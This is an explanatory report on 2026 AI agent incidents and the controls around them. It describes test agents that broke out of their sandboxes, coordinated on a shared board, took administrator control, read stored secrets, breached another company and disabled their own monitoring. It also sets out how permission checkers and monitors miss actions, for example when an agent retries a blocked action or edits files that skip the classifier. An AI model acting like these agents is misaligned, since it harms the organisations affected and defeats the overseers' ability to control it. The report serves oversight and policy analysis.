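That advice was arguably reasonable. A hacking test is meant to elicit hacking, so a port sweep may have looked like expected behavior. The activity that triggered the alert was inside OpenAI's research network, and the staff may not have known about the internet access in May. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed.

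But the responders had found the message board as well as the port sweep. It showed that the agents were no longer working alone in their sandboxes, as the tests required. That was a reason to stop even for someone who cared only about the scores, because results are unreliable when agents share answers. The responders also missed that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the previous evening, which they kept for more than a week.

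Stopping a test does much less harm than delaying a patient's antibiotic, because researchers lose some time and computing power but can run the test again. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, partly because of this incident. Assuming a lost day of testing is no worse than a lost day of that training, giving up one day of testing in June would have been worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-14 chance of avoiding the pause. This calculation leaves out Hugging Face's losses. The on-call staff could not have predicted the two-week pause, but a security team can expect a serious breach to stop work for much longer than a day.

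The response on July 5 was much stronger. The security team had a rebuilt Artifactory running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident, and OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. OpenAI's mistake was restarting the tests on July 7 without dealing with the agents' behavior. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and OpenAI does not explain why the information had not reached them.

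Without it, the leaders had reason to see an ordinary security problem, where somebody finds a hole and the team closes it. But the model behind most of the attack had been in training while the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that during part of that training, agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings for shortcuts. After the team closed one hole, the agent was still good at looking for others.

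The first new runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents reached the internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If they had started with a small batch and watched its network traffic for a day, they would have had a good chance of seeing the problem return. There was also a hint on July 6, before the restart, when the rebuilt Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI lists these attempts in its timeline but does not mention anyone noticing them at the time.

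OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping runs until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and by late afternoon they had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI writes that staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only "later", so at first they may not have known what to stop. In August, the company was still developing a tool to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent.

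### Normalization, poor coordination or hindsight?

These events only partly resemble the normalization of deviance at NASA. The advice on June 27 amounted to accepting a known departure from the rules, much like a waiver. But NASA's engineers used each accepted case of O-ring damage as the baseline for the next decision. By OpenAI's account, its leaders did not know about the message board on July 7, so they could not have used it that way.

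Poor coordination explains more, as it did at signal SN109. One team saw the internet access in May, responders found the message board in June, and the leaders handling the July incident apparently knew about neither. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

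OpenAI has shown that it can stop a model when the right people are watching. It paused internal use of another model, designed to work alone for very long periods, after incidents with it, and rebuilt the safeguards. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI said it caught the problems because it had kept that deployment limited and monitored. Although the company chose which success to publicize, this is further evidence that the ExploitGym runs continued because of gaps in coverage and responsibility, not because OpenAI refuses all delays.

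Normalization may still be a risk, because a familiar kind of misbehavior is not necessarily harmless. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI viewed separate activity by its agents on a wiki as another instance of the misalignment, or unintended behavior, that it had documented in earlier research. Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, reasoned similarly when he asked whether new O-ring damage was within past experience.

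The staff can fairly be excused for some of this, because nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents organize an attack on another company before, and the people on call in June could not have known that this run's successors would. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". For June 27, "should have" is right, because the staff did not need to predict the attack to see that the sandbox had failed.

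This account relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at the company and took no payment from it, apart from free use of its models. But their review did not cover the company's investigation process, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents in training. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. No outsider has published a check of who knew what on June 27 or July 7.

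### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In August OpenAI introduced a version of default to pause, a rule that activity stops unless someone shows within a set time that an alert was false. As the company describes it, the process has four steps:

1. Small detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.
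2. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after it surfaces a concern.
3. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They can end the experiment immediately.
4. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

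The run continued on June 27 because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a good reason to let it continue.

The rule would probably have stopped that run if staff had applied it to the message board, which they knew during the investigation was a real violation. But they might have called the port sweep a false positive because a hacking test had caused it. The June alert also came from a conventional security tool, while OpenAI describes the new rule mainly as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. It would make sense to apply the same deadline to severe alerts from any source, and to state that an alert is not false merely because a test caused the activity.

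The two half-hour periods can add up to an hour, and the first begins only once the monitor has flagged a problem. On July 19, a pause an hour after the alert would still have come well before the agents read the 956 secrets. But an hour would have been too slow at the decisive moment on July 11, when agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 29 minutes after uploading the file they used to get them. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed to act on earlier signs, such as the agents' return to the internet three days before.

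The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule as stopping a run if staff cannot clear the alert in time. OpenAI itself says only that it expects people to pause the run. A tired engineer can miss the alert, and a team with a deadline can persuade itself that the alert is false. OpenAI's plans would add enforcement. It says it is building a system to terminate tests automatically if nobody responds within a short period, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

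The half hour of checking has a real advantage, which is that staff can clear many false positives without interrupting anyone's work:

wrong pauses = false alerts × share that staff cannot clear in time

Suppose the system sends 40 false alerts of the highest severity each month, and staff clear 90% of them within half an hour. The other four would each wrongly pause a run, or 48 runs a year. If there is one real attack a year, the rule is worthwhile when stopping that attack prevents more harm than 48 pauses cause. If every alert caused a pause of the same length, the break-even point would be 480 pauses.

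For many tests, though, OpenAI could pause first and investigate afterward. In the example, 90% of the false alarms would then delay a test by no more than half an hour each, and a real attacker would no longer get the extra half hour. The argument is weaker for large training runs, where a pause may leave thousands of expensive chips idle. But an evaluation like ExploitGym, which runs with the usual safeguards off, seems ideal for pausing first.

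The rule covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. For Astra, a more capable successor that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the monitoring also covers all other use with tools. These requirements would have covered the ExploitGym runs if they had existed in July.

### How the rule has worked since

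There is little public evidence so far. OpenAI's August documents give no count of severe alerts, pauses or false positives. That is understandable for a new system, but it leaves outsiders without a baseline for later results.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and that no system stopped either run automatically. So the 30-minute deadline apparently never applied.

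That is a serious gap, because the rule begins with an alert. In one of the two cases, OpenAI's monitoring-only control kept recording findings, but no human received them. An attempt to turn off alerts should itself be a top-severity event, even if the agent has an innocent reason, because staff can no longer rely on alerts to learn of anything worse.

OpenAI has responded with some blocking. It already required its internal coding agents to run under Auto-Review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. According to Zorz, the company has now instructed that reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is good enough, for every category of work, and to automatically terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement. The default to pause would then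 apply earlier in the process, because agents could not run without adequate monitoring.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use its written reasoning. OpenAI's system does not depend on that reasoning alone, since it also examines actions and internal activity. But if the monitors miss an attack, staff have no alert to clear and so no reason to pause.

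### What outsiders cannot check

Most monitoring inside AI companies happens after an agent has acted, when an AI monitor flags transcripts for human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about such systems, and that neither had published enough for outsiders to judge how well its system works.

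Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to show the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and Anthropic does not report how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious attacks, this result is little evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

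A high success rate at one stage can hide a poor result overall. If the stages are independent, then:

share of attacks escalated = share of activity monitored × share of attacks that reach a reviewer × share that reviewers escalate

If the company monitors 90% of activity, 80% of the attacks in that activity reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the company would escalate only 54% of all attacks. The true figure could be lower if agents are more likely to misbehave where nobody is monitoring them.

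Blockchain News reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of traffic, but chain-of-thought monitors covered none of the ExploitGym runs that led to the attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR pilot study that also found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which left out agent traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts for part of a task. The paper proposes that outside evaluators test whether agents can route their own activity around the monitors.

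GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

- report the share of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks they actually expect.

The fifth is difficult because companies have few real attacks to copy. Before July, a realistic test might have had one agent secretly damage a project. A monitor could do well on that test and still miss an attack in which hundreds of agents each take a small step that looks fairly innocent.

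GovAI's measures also cover little of what happens after reviewers escalate a case. On June 27 people had detected the problem but let the run continue, and on July 19 they took five and a half hours to begin stopping it. Companies should therefore publish how long they take to stop an agent after a severe alert, and how many dismissed alerts later turned out to be real.

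## AI agent products that can log, ask or block

OpenAI can shut down its own test agents, but many agents work for other businesses, which build them on another company's model or buy them ready-made. When one of these agents does something it shouldn't, the response depends partly on settings the business chose, sometimes without realizing they affected safety.

### OpenAI's monitoring for developers

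OpenAI runs a monitor for outside users of its Astra models. The monitor looks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions while reading or moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation.

A developer's program reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company explains that its response to a problem depends on which API the program uses and how the program keeps track of the conversation:

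| How the program sends requests | Does this system monitor them? | Can it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No, but it can alert the developer |
| Chat Completions API | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

An agent carries out a task through a long series of requests. The model proposes an action, the developer's program carries it out, and the program sends back the result and requests the next action. To stop the agent, OpenAI has to recognize the next request as part of the same conversation. It can do so if it carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next (persisted reasoning), if the program keeps one connection open (WebSockets), or if OpenAI's own tool shortens the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). Otherwise,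 OpenAI can spot a problem in one request but can't reliably tell which later request to refuse.

Developers may choose among these options for speed, cost or compatibility with old code, but the choice also determines whether OpenAI can stop their agents. Setting up alerts does not affect whether it can. The developer has to build a system that receives each alert as an ID number and uses it to look up the details. The stated reason is at most a broad category and can be blank.

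Where OpenAI can stop an agent, it does so only after the monitor has flagged something, and the stop does not undo completed actions. If the agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds had worked at a steady rate, stopping it after one minute would have saved about 20,000 of them. That is valuable, but it is closer to after-the-fact monitoring than to a control that checks each deletion first.

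Stopping the agent also depends on the developer's program, which carries out the actions. OpenAI warns that a successfully registered block does not confirm that the agent has stopped, and tells developers not to retry the blocked task automatically. A program that treats the error as an ordinary network fault and restarts the task could accidentally defeat the control.

False positives do more harm in the API than in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that people using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex can sometimes read the monitor's findings and let a paused agent continue. A stopped API conversation can't resume. A developer who loses several hours of an agent's work to a mistaken stop therefore has a reason to switch to alerts only. Letting an authorized person resume the task would weaken that incentive.

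### Log and block settings at the cloud providers

Cloud companies sell controls called guardrails that check a model's inputs and outputs or which tools an agent uses. Most of those below let the customer choose between logging and blocking, but their defaults differ.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers write policies for the tools their agents call, such as a limit on refunds. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a new policy blocks by default. Customers can instead set it to log only, watch it on real traffic for days or weeks, and then turn on blocking with one command. The same command can turn blocking off. AWS gives no time limit for the log-only period.

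AWS reports how many decisions each logged policy would have changed, and calls this number the key signal for when to switch to blocking. If it stays at zero, blocking will not disrupt current traffic. This test is safe but bad to rely on alone, because a policy that never catches anything would pass it and one that would have stopped ten disastrous deletions would not. AWS separately advises customers to check a sample of flagged and unflagged requests by hand when they choose a threshold, which takes more work but can show whether the changed decisions would have been right.

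AWS customers can also put the whole gateway between agents and tools into log-only mode, which overrides the individual policies. The policy list still shows them as "ACTIVE", although none of them can block anything. An auditor checking whether the company enforces its rules has to look at both the gateway setting and the policy settings, or try a forbidden action.

Microsoft supplies a ready-made policy that looks for sensitive data, such as card numbers, in what employees type into its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft, this policy starts in simulation mode, so it only logs what it finds. In a notice, Microsoft (2025) told administrators to create a new policy if they wanted to enforce such rules.

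The difference in defaults makes some sense. A customer who writes an AWS policy presumably wants it to block something, whereas Microsoft's customers did not ask for their policies and could be annoyed if one suddenly interrupted their staff. But customers who did not ask for a policy may not have made anyone responsible for switching it on.

Microsoft limits monitoring in simulation mode to 15 days and keeps the results for 30, according to its *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode*. Simulation alerts appear only in a separate tab, so security staff who watch the usual alert screen won't see them. If an organization does nothing before the simulation expires, monitoring ends but enforcement doesn't start.

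Microsoft's *Get started with the data loss prevention simulation mode* describes an optional setting that turns a policy on automatically if nobody edits it within 15 days. A forgotten policy then starts blocking instead of staying in simulation. It could start before anyone has looked at its false positives, so the setting suits policies whose mistakes are easy to fix. An administrator who edits the policy during those 15 days apparently has to turn it on by hand, and could still put that off.

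Other products lean toward blocking. Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, has an "inspect only" mode and an "inspect and block" mode, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Google Cloud treats an unspecified setting as "inspect and block" in the test version of one reference guide. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its service for building AI applications, guardrails for agents can only block, while guardrails for models can also label a problem without blocking. The agent guardrails are still in preview.

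Removing the monitoring mode does not guarantee more enforcement. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, and it checks the agent's tool calls only if it includes a control for them. A customer who fears mistaken blocks and can't test in a logging mode may leave that control out.

Researchers can't count how many businesses log and how many block, because these settings are private, unlike websites' report-only policies. The Anthropic figures below don't show this either, because they describe individual users of one product, Claude Code. A survey of managers could be inaccurate, since a manager who sees "ACTIVE" beside every AWS policy might wrongly report that the company blocks. The providers could give a much better answer by publishing, from their own records, how many policies start in log-only mode, how many later begin blocking, and how long that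 takes.

### Asking the user

Paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands when asked for approval. This weakens the case for asking as a middle course between logging and blocking, even though the person often knows things the detector doesn't.

That experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the overall approval rate, which Anthropic put at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the commands were safe.

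Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but users evidently read the plans. Asking a few important questions may therefore work better than asking hundreds of small ones.

An approval control that users can turn off tends to protect the people who were already careful. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

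### Replacing the user with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which leaves these approvals to its classifier, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it would have missed.

Data from real use show a pattern similar to the experiment's. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm.

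The classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic's figures show that the second trades safety for convenience. A quick check wrongly flags 8.5% of legitimate actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower check then reviews the flagged actions, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

At the imaginary company with 100 harmful actions among a million a day, the slower check lets through about ten more harmful actions daily but avoids about 81,000 wrong blocks, or roughly 7,800 for each extra miss. That is a good trade for ordinary commands, but it may not be for a command that could erase the only copy of something valuable, because one such deletion could do more damage than 7,800 retries. A company could reasonably want the stricter first check's decision to be final for irreversible actions.

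In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Independent researchers have found the same weakness in other products. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. They blocked legitimate actions at about the same rate as forbidden ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart on these tasks.

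The tasks were deliberately hard. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for a group of projects without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. A human reviewer with only that information might have approved the deletion too.

The researchers then added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to Alex, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

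| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Legitimate actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Improving both error rates at once is unusual, since moving a threshold normally lowers one and raises the other. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the added rules came from the same answer key used for scoring, and a real company will not think of every rule in advance. Still, writing down who owns what takes little effort, and in this test it helped far more than a better model did. With stronger models from the same companies, the checkers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's missed fewer, but only because the stronger model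 refused to answer when asked for a careful second look, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The checkers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker was given the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions and wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent might therefore get a blocked action approved by proposing it again, which is a good reason to limit retries.

Auto mode's classifier can't block actions that are never sent to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the deliberately ambiguous outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that overstepped. Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier because programmers can normally reverse them. But in this test some of those files controlled real jobs and stored data. When the usual command for deleting something was missing, the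 agent edited the file instead, though it wasn't trying to evade the check. The classifier also missed 70% of the overstepping actions that it checked.

Auto mode seems good at stopping obviously dangerous commands but poor at judging whether a command is allowed when permission is unclear. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for users who already check every command carefully.

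### Rehberger's warning and the incidents of 2026

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies and their customers were normalizing unsafe use of agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes his main points. A language model does not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is trying to mislead it. But most of the time nothing goes wrong, so organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. They then give agents more power and check them less because "it worked last time".

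The growth in rules that let commands run without asking fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Users may have come to believe that the agent is safe, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, or they may be tired of approving commands. Anthropic could distinguish the two by checking whether users loosen their settings after a long run without trouble or mainly after a burst of permission prompts.

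By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that autumn more agents reportedly destroyed people's work. The companies did change their safeguards. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, and Anthropic made a blocking control the default, although the reason it gave was that people were approving prompts without reading them. Rehberger was right that uneventful use was a poor guide to the danger, but too pessimistic if the argument was that safeguards would only weaken.

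These incidents also did not involve prompt injection, the attack that worried Rehberger most. In that attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face shows that trusting an agent's actions is dangerous, but because no outsider hijacked those agents, it does not show how well products resist a deliberate attack.

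Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The attacks consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with about 4% of such scenarios working. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The same test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a checker helps, because Codex's automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19% to 6%.

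Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within weeks Rehberger had published an attack that beat auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

Willison had predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026. In August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation that it could stop prompt injection. One worry was a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running tests. The download looks like routine work, so a checker is unlikely to block it, but the second package could steal any data the agent can reach.

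Willison responded by working on ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if something triggered the wrong behavior. This makes agents less useful, since one that can't reach the production database can't repair it. But it enforces limits without a detector, so operators have no alerts to ignore and no monitoring period to extend.

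## Laws and proposals that would make AI companies act on what they log

AWS sets no limit on how long a customer may leave an agent's controls in log-only mode, and very few laws set one either. Most legal duties concerning AI logs and incidents require a company to produce information. They come in four kinds:

- keep records of what the system does
- be able to stop the system
- stop the system under stated conditions
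- report incidents to somebody outside the company.

A company can meet the record-keeping duty with a monitoring-only control and use the same log to write its incident reports. It can also install an off switch that nobody uses. Only a duty to stop under stated conditions would force it to interrupt a violation.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, education and policing. A voluntary EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

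| Provision | Operative words | Duty | Is a monitoring-only control enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | Keep records | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | Be able to stop | Yes, if somebody can also halt the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Users of a system that may present a risk "shall suspend the use of that system" | Stop under stated conditions | No |
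| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers "shall report any serious incident" | Report | Yes, if somebody reads the log |
| EU code of practice | Signatories "only proceed" if they find the risks acceptable | Stop under stated conditions | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable without blocking |
| SB 53, safety framework | Developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one | Depends on the framework | Yes, unless the framework promises more |
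| SB 53, incidents | Report "within 15 days" | Report | Yes |
| RAISE Act, incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report | Yes |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, so a duty like Article 14's would not have changed what happened. Article 26 requires organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That would help where nobody knows who may stop a system, but it leaves the decision to stop it to the people assigned.

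Article 26 also contains the strongest duty to stop using a system. Suppose a European employer's log shows that its hiring software rejects women far more often than equally qualified men. If the employer has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer in New York City could post the same result and keep using the software. Article 26 also requires the European employer to monitor the system, so failing to notice the pattern would be a poor excuse.

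The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to hiring software and other stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Systems intended for public authorities may not have to comply until August 2, 2030. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin will face no new obligations unless their makers significantly change the design.

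Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 73 is in another chapter and formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

The high-risk rules also don't cover most of the agents in this report's earlier examples. A coding agent that deletes a company's files usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, however much damage it does.

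The EU's code of practice comes closer to the situation at OpenAI because it covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. A company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must reduce them before continuing, but it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, although Meta must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties for such models. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

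SB 53 likewise makes companies keep promises that they draft themselves. If a developer promises in its framework to pause training within an hour of a severe alert and then fails to, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises only to "take appropriate action" may comply by logging the alert and holding a meeting. The law therefore gives developers' lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments. The penalty is also small for these companies. The framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

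California's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so it may well have fallen outside the definition.

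In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act under which a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The industry had a fair complaint that "unreasonable risk" is vague, since a developer could learn only in court whether it had broken the law. But legislators could have addressed this by stating more precisely when deployment was prohibited.

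Unlike the US government's e-mail directive for federal agencies, none of these laws sets a deadline for companies to move a control from logging to blocking.

### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

One American document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, addresses what happens after a company finds a problem. The heads of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems it finds. If OpenAI had had such a team in June, somebody would have been responsible for following up on the agents' message board.

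However, the accord creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, proposed going much further two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers holding it back at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because they have to. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants Congress to require:

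- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models.
- Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
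- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, after following a defined administrative process.

Outside tests done only before training and release would probably have missed the message board, because the agents built it during a run. An embedded evaluator might have found it. But an evaluator who can see everything and can't intervene is another monitoring-only control, unless they can take findings to someone with the power to act.

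Even then, the government would be too slow for an emergency. The agents took 29 minutes to get and share Hugging Face's credentials, and no fair administrative process works that fast. The government is better suited to decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether OpenAI could restart its tests on July 7.

The size of a penalty also affects whether a regulator would use it. Wrongly blocking an entire training run could cost a company a fortune, so under the break-even rule a regulator would need strong evidence to block one, and might never do so. Congress's first deadline for positive train control had a similar problem because its main penalty was too drastic to use. If a regulator could also order a three-day pause of a single experiment, it could act on weaker evidence.

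The waiting period doesn't require a detector or a regulator's judgment about a particular alert. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its proposed length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

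Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

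Häggström is right that two weeks is a short wait, and Amodei himself calls it a "first small step", but what the company has to do before the wait ends matters more than its length. Even 14 days could prevent some accidents if the company must resolve every severe alert from the new model before using it for research. Without such a requirement, a 90-day wait might only delay the model's use.

As of early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed.

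### The regulatory-capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes this accusation against Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen quote him describing its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argues that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses build.

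Fixed costs support his argument. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million could not pay. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

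VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their guardrails. Those warnings are a reason to worry about small models, but they don't show that a small company should have to pay for the same evaluators as Anthropic. They even strengthen Sacks's suspicion that the rules would spread.

A better reply is that legislators can exempt small companies, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. Sacks has partly accepted this approach. In October he wrote about a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations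 as a frontier model.

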